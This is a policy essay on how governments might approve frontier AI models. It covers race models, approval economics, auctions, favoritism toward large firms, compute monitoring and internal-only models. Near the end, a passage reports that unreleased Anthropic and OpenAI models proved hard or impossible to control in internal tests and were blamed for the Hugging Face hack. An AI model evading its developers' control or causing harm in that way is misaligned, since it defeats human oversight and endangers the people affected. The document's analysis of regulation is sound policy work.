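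Singh and colleagues also prove that perfect sorting is possible only if every random mixture of failing models also fails. Checklists often break this condition. Suppose a regulator allows harmful answers to at most 6 percent of test questions about chemistry and at most 6 percent of those about hacking. One model gives harmful answers to 10 percent of the chemistry questions and none of the hacking questions, and a second model does the reverse. Both models fail, but a company that sends each question to one of the two at random averages 5 percent on both subjects and passes without improving either model. A user who wants a dangerous answer about chemistry can keep asking until the first model replies.

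The regulator could refuse any result that such a mixture might have produced, but it would then also refuse an honest company whose single model scored 5 percent on both. It could instead set one pass mark for the average of the two subjects. A mixture can't have a higher average than the better of its two models, so a company would gain nothing by mixing them. But excellent results in hacking could then make up for terrible ones in chemistry. Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator sees only a model's outputs. An inspector with access to the company's systems could find out that two models were answering and test each separately.

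### A race in which safety costs speed

The investment example leaves out competition over who finishes first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race among *n* teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind which of them succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

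Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

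Neither team gains by becoming safer while the other's safety level stays at 0.5. If one team raised its level to 0.8, its chance of winning would fall from 50 percent to about 25 percent, and its chance of a successful project would fall from 25 percent to about 20 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues do not include a regulator in their model, but adding one that requires both teams to reach a safety level of 0.8 would reduce the chance of disaster to 20 percent. Each team would still win half the time, and its chance of success would rise from 25 to 40 percent. Both teams would benefit, although neither would have moved to 0.8 while the other stayed at 0.5. The rule removes the penalty for safety only up to 0.8, so a team that preferred 0.9 would still be at a disadvantage against one that stopped at the minimum.

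If the rule binds only one team, the other does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.69. The exempt team wins 61 percent of the time. It succeeds 42 percent of the time, slightly more than under the common rule, while the bound team succeeds only 31 percent of the time. The chance of disaster is about 27 percent, still far below the 50 percent without a rule. In this model, a rule that binds only some developers can reduce the danger while rewarding the less safe developer.

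Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests a way to make escape harder. Businesses that buy AI services would face penalties if they didn't check that a model was on a national register, much as employers do if they don't check that a worker is allowed to work. Foreign developers would need to register to reach those customers, and the government could halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Hadfield's register requires only disclosure, but a regulator could restrict it to approved models. The register would have less effect on private individuals who download a foreign model.

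Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* equal to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer safety precautions. This is a reason to let developers report their models' capabilities to the regulator in confidence before release.

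### Safety rules without a speed limit

In a newer model, companies would partly undo a safety requirement by moving faster. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. Each gains a commercial advantage by reaching very advanced AI early, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. The most dangerous period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace of research for all three to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

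If a law makes every company spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the companies also shift computing power from their customers to capability research, raising its share from 50 to 75 percent. The White House accord doesn't limit speed either, and Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race.

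Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a published scenario rather than estimating them, so the direction of the results matters more than their size. Companies in the model compete only on arrival dates, and the winner collects the prize without showing a regulator that its system is safe, as an approval regime would require. If an unsafe system couldn't be sold, finishing first with one would be worth much less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports this reasoning with a model of a race to build artificial general intelligence. Competitors in that model always deploy too early, but making them liable for harm raises the cost of unsafe deployment, and sharing the prize reduces the incentive to be first.

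Most of this research may exaggerate the pressure to cut corners. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models largely assume an arms race or a winner-take-all market, and that few researchers have tried to quantify the effects of regulation. If several companies can profit from similar AI systems, being first matters less, so companies have less reason to skimp on safety but also less to gain from early approval.

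### What approval does to testing

Economists and political scientists have modeled approval, usually with drugs in mind, more closely than they have modeled AI races. In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Henry and Ottaviani study a company that pays for tests and a regulator that decides whether to approve the product. The company wants approval whether or not the product is good. It keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough to win approval, or so weak that further tests aren't worth the money.

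Suppose a regulator gains 10 from approving a safe AI model and loses 90 from approving a dangerous one. It breaks even on approval when it is 90 percent sure the model is safe. If the company can apply only once, and the regulator must answer yes or no on the evidence presented, the company stops testing as soon as the regulator is 90 percent sure. If everyone starts out 60 percent sure and tests are free and instant, the company wins approval two-thirds of the time (0.6 ÷ 0.9), and one in ten approved models is dangerous. On average, the regulator gains nothing from the testing.

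A regulator that can demand more evidence will set a stricter standard. It then approves fewer dangerous models, but companies also give up sooner on doubtful ones, because those models are less likely to meet the standard and the companies would have to pay for more tests. Some of the abandoned models are safe. A stricter standard can therefore produce more evidence about promising models and less about the rest.

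Henry and Ottaviani show that the regulator and companies both gain if the regulator can commit to a standard before testing starts. The regulator would then choose a somewhat lower standard than it would insist on case by case, because the lower standard persuades companies to keep testing. This supports publishing the conditions in advance, which the US government had not done for its framework by October 2026. But when tests are expensive or losses from delay are high, society can be better off if companies, rather than the regulator, decide when to stop testing.

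Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, add that a company usually knows more about its product than the regulator. In their model, the company can run up to two tests before it applies, and the regulator sees the results. Companies with favorable private information and a successful first test tend to apply early, while the others test again or drop out. This lets the regulator deter the worst products, but not screen out those that fall just short of its standard. The average approved product is often only just good enough.

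In their model, more bad products also get through when applying is expensive, because the regulator takes an application as a sign of quality and approves more readily. The fee in Singh and colleagues' model doesn't have this effect because the regulator fixes the terms of the license in advance. A regulator that charged a high fee would therefore need to avoid relaxing its tests in response.

Carpenter and Ting compared their predictions about mistaken approvals with FDA decisions on new drugs and found consistent support. One surprising prediction was that regulators are more likely to approve a large company's bad product after short testing, and a small company's after long testing.

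These predictions depend on the regulator seeing the tests. Henry and Ottaviani's findings would still hold if a company saw the test results first, but only if it could prove what it had found and the regulator knew how long it had been testing. But an AI developer can run 50 private tests and submit the best ten. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which people playing researchers could choose their samples strategically to win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved much as theory predicted and always benefited from being able to choose, but the evaluators' behavior departed significantly from the theory.

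Both models of approval also treat a product's quality as fixed: a molecule is either safe or unsafe, and testing reveals which. They therefore support the premise that approval can help a regulator tell good products from bad ones, but they are little help in predicting whether companies will build safer ones. An AI developer can retrain a model that fails, so approval could improve AI models more than it improves drugs. It could also encourage developers to train their models to pass the tests.

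### Regulation by auction

A plain pass mark gives companies no reason to exceed it. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, prove this for a simple case in which safer models cost more to build and the regulator approves every model above a set level. Each company spends exactly enough to pass, or doesn't apply. They propose a contest to change this:

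1. The regulator announces the pass mark, a deadline for submissions, a release date and a premium, such as a tax credit or faster deployment.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, and submits it. It can't recover this money if it fails.
3. The regulator rejects every model below the pass mark and approves the rest for release.
4. It pairs the approved models at random, and the more compliant model in each pair earns the premium.

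Under these rules, companies that take part do best by spending more than the minimum. Suppose passing costs 50, and the total value each company places on release and the premium is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. A company that values the premium at 20 would then spend about 55.5. In theoretical calculations for two assumed distributions of company values, the contest increased participation by up to about 15 percent and compliance spending by up to about 20 percent, compared with a simple pass mark.

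Bornstein and colleagues tested their assumption that safety costs more. They trained image classifiers on data in which the minority group's share rose from 5 to 50 percent, as if a company had paid to collect more examples. A measure of unfairness between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Fairness is only one kind of compliance, and other kinds may not improve so steadily with spending.

The main weakness of the argument about safer developers is that every company in the auction pays the same price for a given level of safety. Companies differ only in how much they value release and the premium, so the premium tends to go to the company that wants it most, which could be the one with the most customers. The contest would also favor careful companies if they could reach a high level of safety for less money, but that is an additional assumption.

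The auction also needs a single safety score that the regulator can measure accurately. Random pairing can be unfair, since the second-safest model gets nothing if it is paired with the safest. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the pairing many times, or rewarding each company according to its rank. In frontier AI, a company that finished a model just after the deadline would have to wait for the next round. Companies would also have a reason to keep safety methods from their rivals, because by sharing them they could lose the premium. A second, higher pass mark with a reward for every company that reached it would avoid both the wait and the secrecy, though companies would again have no reason to go beyond it.

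### Choosing a reward

Instead of money, a regulator could reward companies with easier regulation:

| Reward | When companies would value it most | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Faster review | Models go out of date quickly | A hurried review misses problems |
| Wider permitted use | A narrow license excludes many customers | More people can misuse the model if the assessment was wrong |
| Fewer repeat tests | The company updates its models often | Updates make the model worse and nobody notices |

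For a model that brings in $1 billion a year, a review that is 40 days shorter is worth about $110 million. If extra safeguards raise a company's chance of the faster review by 50 percentage points, the company gains by spending up to about $55 million on them. The regulator can speed up a review without weakening it by moving the company to the front of the queue or assigning more staff. But priority in the queue gives no advantage if every company qualifies for it.

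Wider permitted use seems a better reward for safer developers than faster review or fewer tests, because it requires more safety where there is more risk. A company whose model passed only the basic tests might be allowed to sell it to selected businesses, while one whose model showed much stronger protection against misuse could offer it to the public. Faster review and fewer tests can reduce scrutiny just when a company has an incentive to look safe. But wider use is a weak reward for a company that only wanted to sell to businesses, and limits on use are hard to apply to a model that anyone can download.

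Fewer repeat tests would suit companies that update their models every week. The regulator could keep some pressure on them by testing a random tenth of updates and restoring the full set of repeat tests after a serious failure.

A fourth option is protection from lawsuits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorize several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part and were certified would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. Release would not depend on certification, so a developer that refused it could still sell its model but would face the ordinary risk of being sued.

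Protection from liability for customers' misuse would be worth little to developers if courts rarely held them responsible for it. If courts often did, many developers would join the certification scheme, but they would then pay for less of the harm. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, liability is one of the things that discourage early deployment, so the protection could weaken an incentive that was already working. The certifiers' standard would have to be strict enough to make up for this.

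### Whether such rewards have changed conduct

Bornstein and colleagues mention the FDA's Fast Track and Priority Review programs as existing rewards but don't examine whether these programs changed what drug companies did. Similar programs have had mixed results.

The clearest success is in testing medicines in children. In 1997 Congress offered companies six more months without generic competition if they ran the pediatric studies the FDA requested. A company could earn the extension even if the drug turned out not to work in children. Companies have earned it for more than 200 drugs. But the extra months were worth most for drugs with large sales to adults, which were not always the drugs children most needed.

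Faster review has a weaker record as an incentive. In 2007 Congress created a voucher for companies that won approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease, and it later extended the program to rare childhood diseases. A company can use its voucher to speed up the review of another drug or sell it, and one sold for $350 million in 2015. Yet the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2020 that the few studies of vouchers had found little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had played some part in their decisions, but only one called them pivotal.

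The difference may be that a company can decide to run a study and be fairly sure of finishing it, while developing a new drug takes many years and usually fails. If so, AI companies would respond more to a regulator that rewards specific work, such as an extra round of outside testing, than to one that rewards a breakthrough in safety. But some improvements to AI models take only weeks, so AI companies might respond to rewards for results more readily than drug companies do.

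There is less evidence for the effect of fewer inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts workplaces with exemplary safety programs from routine inspections. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that OSHA had not properly assessed what this exemption program achieved and couldn't be sure that only qualified workplaces took part. Low injury rates among members would not have shown that the program made them safer, because workplaces that were already safe were the most likely to be admitted. To find out whether a reward changes conduct, an AI regulator would need to record how companies behaved before it announced the reward.

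## Whether approval favours safer firms or larger and better-connected ones

The argument about safer developers assumes that a company wins approval because its models are safe. It might instead win because it is large, or because it has friends in government. A list of approved models wouldn't show which explanation was right, but a regulator that kept good records could find out:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
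|---|---|---|
| Safety | Approved models do better than refused ones on tests by a team that doesn't know who made them | Among models with equal results, size or donations still predict approval |
| Size | Large companies get faster approval for equally safe models, whichever party is in power | Small companies apply as often as large ones and wait no longer |
| Political favor | A company's chances change with the presidency although its models don't | Donors to both parties do equally well |

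A regulator could favor both safer firms and larger or better-connected ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, are also among the largest developers, so a regulator that favored size might approve many of the same models as one that favored safety. Researchers could learn the most from small companies with good test results and large companies with poor ones. They would also have to look for companies that never applied, because high costs may have deterred them.

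### What compliance costs do to small companies

Suppose testing, paperwork and security for one model cost $20 million, whatever the size of the developer. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and 20 percent for one with $100 million. If the smaller company expects to earn only $15 million from the model, it won't apply, even if its model is safer than anything the larger company sells.

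Delay makes this worse. If the smaller company has $30 million in the bank and spends $4 million a month on staff and computing, paying for the application and waiting two months for the review would leave it with $2 million.

Some costs rise with size, since more capable models need more tests. Small companies suffer most when the regulator requires the same long list of tests of every company.

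### Why a neutral regulator can favor large companies

Political scientists and economists have often attributed the advantages of large companies to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) showed that large companies can have the same advantages even when the regulator has not been captured.

The regulator in his model wants to protect its reputation for keeping consumers safe. Approving a bad drug would do lasting damage to that reputation, so the regulator has a reason to wait for more evidence, while patients who want the drug press it to decide. It revises its estimate of the drug's danger as trial results come in, and approves the drug when the estimate falls below a limit. It sets a stricter limit when it is less certain.

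Large companies benefit because the regulator knows them. A drug's danger depends partly on how careful its maker is, which the regulator learns from the company's earlier products. Carpenter measures the remaining uncertainty about a company as a variance. It is 1 for a newcomer and 1/(1 + *n*) for a company with *n* approved products and none pending, so after nine approvals it is 0.1. Because the regulator is less uncertain about an established company, it approves that company's next product sooner, on average, than a newcomer's. This can happen even if the company's safety record is somewhat worse than average. The advantage shrinks in a long review, as the regulator learns more about the product itself.

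Large companies also tend to enter new markets first. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and each new drug cures 40 percent of those who still have it. The first drug cures 400 people, the second 240 and the third 144. Fewer patients are left to press for each new drug, so the regulator has less reason to approve it quickly. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the second drug would have to cure two-thirds of the remaining patients to matter as much as the first.

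If familiarity is the cause, as Carpenter's theory holds, and not capture, much of the large companies' advantage should disappear among companies with the same number of past applications. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested this on 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Familiarity and early entry explained as much as 70 percent of the large companies' advantage in approval times, and familiarity alone explained 30 to 55 percent. Mergers strengthened the familiarity effect. The study found no consistent evidence that political clout, measured partly by lobbying budgets, explained the advantage.

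They had full company data for only 538 drugs, and they treated drugs that the FDA had not approved as if they were still waiting, which they acknowledged was a weakness. Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, found faster reviews for companies that did more research and were less diversified. Her explanation is more closely related to safety, since she thinks reviewers took most company traits as signs of a company's reputation or the quality of its application.

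Later evidence also suggests that new products wait longer for approval when the regulator knows more about older ones. *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals* (University of Texas at Austin, 2020) describes a study of 291 drugs approved over 35 years. More than half of newer drugs took over 20 months to win approval when the FDA had more information about existing drugs for the same condition, compared with only 20 percent when it had less. An AI regulator that built its tests around the first approved models could similarly delay an unfamiliar design, even a safer one.

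In frontier AI, the regulator's familiarity with a developer would probably matter more than early entry. A large developer might submit several models a year, while a startup might submit one every two years. Carpenter expects early entrants to gain less when new products arrive quickly, as AI models do.

### Concentration after Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began enforcing in May 2018, doesn't require approval, but it shows that a costly rule can favour large firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, followed more than 27,000 websites and the companies that supply them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, the websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest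 suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained market share.

The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, but Johnson and colleagues found that it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators examined most closely. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose and that most suppliers lost share.

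These results don't prove that compliance costs caused the rise in concentration. *Data minimization & concentration* also suggests that large suppliers may have had better products or complied better with the law. If they complied better, the law was partly rewarding the conduct it was meant to encourage. An AI regulator would have the same trouble interpreting a rise in concentration unless it had separate evidence about safety.

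### Developers that publish their weights

Developers that publish their models' weights would have trouble meeting some conditions however much they spent, because they can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that companies that control their models can comply with licensing more easily, and that existing standards mostly reflect how those companies work.

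Some of the disadvantage for developers who release their models openly is justified. A mistaken approval does more harm if nobody can reverse it, so a regulator that cared only about safety would be stricter before an open release. Large firms can face this disadvantage too, since Meta has published the weights of its Llama models. A fair condition would require the developer to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, since a user could remove them. A model without dangerous abilities would pass, and the developer wouldn't have to promise to control it later.

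*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the White House's framework who said that it wouldn't apply to open models. The exemption spares developers of these models the cost of a review. Its risk was limited in August because open models were less capable than the best American ones, but it will become more dangerous as they catch up. A company could also avoid review by publishing its model's weights, which is the one kind of release it can't reverse.

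### The companies that have read the framework

The White House previewed its unpublished AI framework to a select group of technology companies in August, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that only big companies have read the rules.

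More than two dozen organizations, from Public Citizen to the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity, asked the president in September to publish the White House AI framework. They accepted that he might need to withhold some parts for security, but warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the text.

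A company that knows what triggers a review can prepare during training and might save several weeks. But developers far behind the frontier have little to prepare for, and those that publish their weights may be exempt. The framework's secrecy is most likely to hurt companies that are close to the threshold but were not invited to the preview. There is no public evidence that any of them has lost time or customers. If the government invited companies because they build the most capable models, the preview favoured them for their size rather than their political connections.

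### Rewarding friends and punishing opponents

The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use approval against his opponents. In one hypothetical example, he secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, and denies the Democrats the same access. In another, he holds back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family has invested. The think tank cites the administration's record of targeting its enemies, including the Defense Department's long dispute with Anthropic, but concedes that the June restrictions on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

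Some opponents of regulation share the concern. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that any administration with a veto could demand concessions, perhaps starting with safeguards against cyberweapons and ending with an explanation of why a model disagrees with federal policy. In his account, China's algorithm registry began as a light registration requirement and became a licensing system, as officials withheld approval until a model's ideology satisfied them.

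The best measurements of political favor come from tariffs. After the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, companies could apply for exemptions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that past donations to the president's party raised a company's chance of success and donations to the opposition lowered it. Of more than 7,000 applications from public companies, 1,022 (14.6 percent) succeeded, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Donations Improved Odds of Avoiding Trump Tariffs, Study Finds* (2024). Donating $35,000 to Republicans raised the chance of success by 3.9 percentage points, to about 18.5 percent. The Cato Institute reports that an increase of one standard deviation in donations to Democrats lowered the chance by 3.4 points.

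Fotak and colleagues concluded that the pattern pointed to an exchange of favors rather than to well-connected companies giving officials better information. KEYT reported that in at least one case, two companies asked for an exemption for exactly the same product and officials granted only one. The researchers didn't study exemptions under President Biden.

Political connections therefore seem to have mattered for tariff exemptions but not consistently for drug approvals. One likely reason is that drug reviewers judge every applicant on clinical trial results, while trade officials had more discretion. Two programs are too few to prove that discretion made the difference. But the American review of AI models currently looks more like the tariff process, because its criteria are secret and White House officials take part.

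### The independence of the testing center

Loesel would rely on voluntary testing at CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has been gaining influence over it. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the adviser and the director to help manage the center.

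The Associated Press reported on November 8 that center staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. The report doesn't identify any finding that officials have changed.

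The center also gets only $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, which is less than Sexton's figure of $15 million and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so outsiders can't check whether the government treats equally safe models alike.

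The administration has some good arguments. A White House official told The Information that the change was a response to coordination problems, which are plausible when the NSA, the Commerce Department and two White House offices all help review models. Supporters say that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions, but pointed to its AI task force and to a report on AI's risks that Trump had commissioned. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the administration as trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States falls behind China. A voluntary framework that exempts cheaper open models fits that aim, and it costs small developers less than a license would.

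These arguments justify coordination and some secrecy. They don't explain why the center had to stop publishing all its reports.

### Remedies and their costs

A size threshold would spare small developers the fixed costs of approval, but a small company could release a dangerous model without review. Companies just below the threshold would also have a reason to stay there. A safer rule would exempt small companies from some paperwork and company-wide duties but still require testing for any model that might be dangerous.

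Public funding for testing would keep the tests and lower the cost to small developers. Paying $10 million for each of 20 applications a year would cost the government $200 million, or 20 times the testing center's current budget. Fees from large companies could cover some of this. Drug companies pay fees for FDA reviews under a 1992 law. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* reports that the listed fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996, and that the agency spent most of the fee revenue on hiring.

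Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and Berndt, Gottschalk and Philipson attribute about two-thirds of the decline to the fee laws. *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms* (Olson, 2000) found that reviewers also became less responsive to differences among companies. A well-staffed regulator may therefore give large companies less of an advantage, but an agency can come to depend on the companies that pay for it.

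Published criteria would let newcomers prepare as thoroughly as the companies that saw the preview. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government keeps its assessment methods classified. The government could likewise publish which abilities trigger an AI review and keep its methods for assessing them classified. However, some developers would design their models to stay just under the threshold, so officials would need to update it often.

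Small companies would gain most from a deadline for approval decisions because they are least able to wait. A deadline would also stop officials from punishing a company by never giving it an answer. De Mooy would allow release when time runs out unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. The regulator might then have to allow the release of a complicated model before finishing its tests.

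She also wants written reasons for every decision, based on published standards. Outsiders could then compare similar cases and notice, for example, if two models with the same flaw received different decisions. Writing reasons takes staff away from testing, and officials would have to redact details that could help attackers. Officials could also hide favoritism behind vague language. The law could make this harder by requiring them to explain any departure from an earlier decision about a similar model.

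An appeal to a court would give a company some protection against a hostile administration. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any restriction on a model, and possibly a way for Congress to override the restriction. The Constitution may require prompt court review in some cases. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classifies limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, in which officials block speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof.

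But after a year-long lawsuit, the model could have lost its commercial value, and large companies can afford better lawyers. Judges may also defer to the government on national security. A specialist panel that had to rule within 30 days would be cheaper and faster, and a company that lost could still go to court.

An independent agency would do the most to limit political favor, especially if its leaders had fixed terms and its staff didn't report to the White House. Elected officials would then have less control over decisions that affect national security, and coordinating with intelligence agencies could get harder. Independence wouldn't remove the advantage of size, because even Carpenter's neutral regulator favors familiar companies. The agency could reduce that advantage by not telling some of its testers which company made a model, though they might recognize the model from its answers.

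Published criteria and written reasons seem the best value because they cost little and reduce the effect of both favoritism and unfamiliarity. De Mooy's proposal for annual statistics on reviews, their length and their outcomes would also cost little. If the agency included each developer's size and number of past applications, researchers could start to separate the explanations for which developers get approved.

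### Whether fewer companies would be easier to oversee

Supporters of approval could reply that some concentration is acceptable because a regulator can watch five companies more closely than 50. Companies with fewer competitors might also race less recklessly, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

If approval leaves few companies in the market, a regulator may find it harder to punish any of them. Suspending one of ten companies with equal market shares would remove a tenth of the supply, while suspending one of two would remove half. Hospitals, banks and government agencies that depend on the suspended model would then press the regulator to give way. The two companies would also have more money for lobbying and more influence over the next set of rules. If both made the same mistake, customers would have fewer alternatives.

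Easier oversight is a weak reason to welcome a market with fewer companies. It may be acceptable to lose companies that can't make their models safe, but when safe companies drop out because they can't afford to apply, the remaining ones gain power without their models becoming any safer.

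## Detecting and punishing breaches of the conditions

A regulator can suspend a company only after finding out that it broke the rules. The simplest breach is to train or release a model without applying for approval.

### Finding models that need approval

Large-scale training is hard to hide from whoever supplies the computers. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for about 96 days. Carpenter and Ezell think companies that provide computing power could notice runs on this scale even if the developer didn't report them.

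This check is weaker when the developer owns the data center, as Google does, because no outside supplier sees the work. Chip sales and electricity use would show the regulator that a company has a lot of computing power, but not how the company uses it. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes that a separate agency track large-scale computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security might take on this role, because it already regulates exports of advanced chips. But no agency had a developed mandate for it when Ayobami wrote.

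Computing records will also miss a growing number of dangerous models as training gets cheaper. Ball estimated in 2025 that better algorithms and cheaper computing together cut the cost of a given capability about tenfold in a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, and many more companies could afford it. Developers can spread training over hardware in several places, although Ball knew of only modestly sophisticated models trained this way.

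The regulator could see more if the chips themselves reported what they were computing. Ball objects that this would build a security hole into every AI chip. He notes that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through a wiretapping system the US government required. Monitored chips might also push developers toward an underground market. Reports from data centers reveal less, but they avoid these dangers.

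Modified models are even harder to find. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing that went into the original model, so a company could win approval for one version and sell a riskier one without leaving much trace. The regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, and inspectors could check whether the weights on the company's servers match it. Many wouldn't match, because companies update their models almost weekly. The company would have to log every update, and the law would have to define which updates create a new model.

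Fingerprints don't help once a developer has published a model's weights. A regulator can usually identify the company that published them, but not the thousands of people who may retrain their own copies. The regulator could still act against businesses that sell a modified version or run one for customers.

A foreign developer may not appear in American computing records. The national register that Hadfield proposes would catch some foreign models when someone tried to sell them, because commercial buyers would have to check it. Software might verify a model's registration each time a customer sent the model a request, so that a suspension took effect almost at once. But the register wouldn't reveal a model that a foreign company kept to itself. Hadfield also leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own work should have to check the register.

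Carpenter and Ezell think strict rules could drive laboratories to countries with looser ones, but drug regulation developed in the opposite direction. Europe used to accept weaker experiments and less complete data than the United States did, then moved toward the American approach, and many observers now think European rules are stricter than American ones. That is some reason to doubt that AI regulation must become a race to the bottom, though drug regulators had decades to converge.

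### Models that companies never release

A rule on release doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some would reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others question whether to train new ones at all.

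An unreleased model can still affect the outside world. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a company can get a lot of value from a model without releasing it. Some people Mills spoke to suggest that companies could keep their best models to themselves and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. A law on release would have to specify whether selling such a product counts as release. If it doesn't, a company could earn money from a model that no regulator had approved.

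Release conditions could make companies more likely to keep models for internal use. Suppose a model is worth $600 million to its developer for internal research, and release would add $200 million. Without a rule, the company releases it. If meeting the conditions costs $250 million, the company is better off keeping the model internal. The rule then protects the public from misuse by customers but leaves the model's most valuable use unsupervised. Even a company that applies for approval can use its model internally while it waits, so a long review increases its lead over everyone else.

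Mills's report isn't evidence that approval rules have had this effect, because no American law required approval and the employees were worried about safety, not the cost of compliance. The report shows that people in these companies regard internal use as a real alternative to release. It also shows that internal use doesn't settle a careful company's safety concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

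*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would count internal use as deployment. It would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their models would be subject to safety standards and inspections no matter who used them. The developers would send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research. The reports would include the share of computing that went to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people checked. A developer would have four business days to report a major change.

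Internal use has no customers who might complain, so the government would have to rely heavily on company records. Inspectors could compare these records with data-center logs, and employees could tell the regulator about false ones. It is also hard to say when internal use begins, since researchers often try out a model while still training it. Requiring approval before training would avoid this problem, but the regulator would then have to decide before anyone could test the finished model.

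### Trusting the evidence

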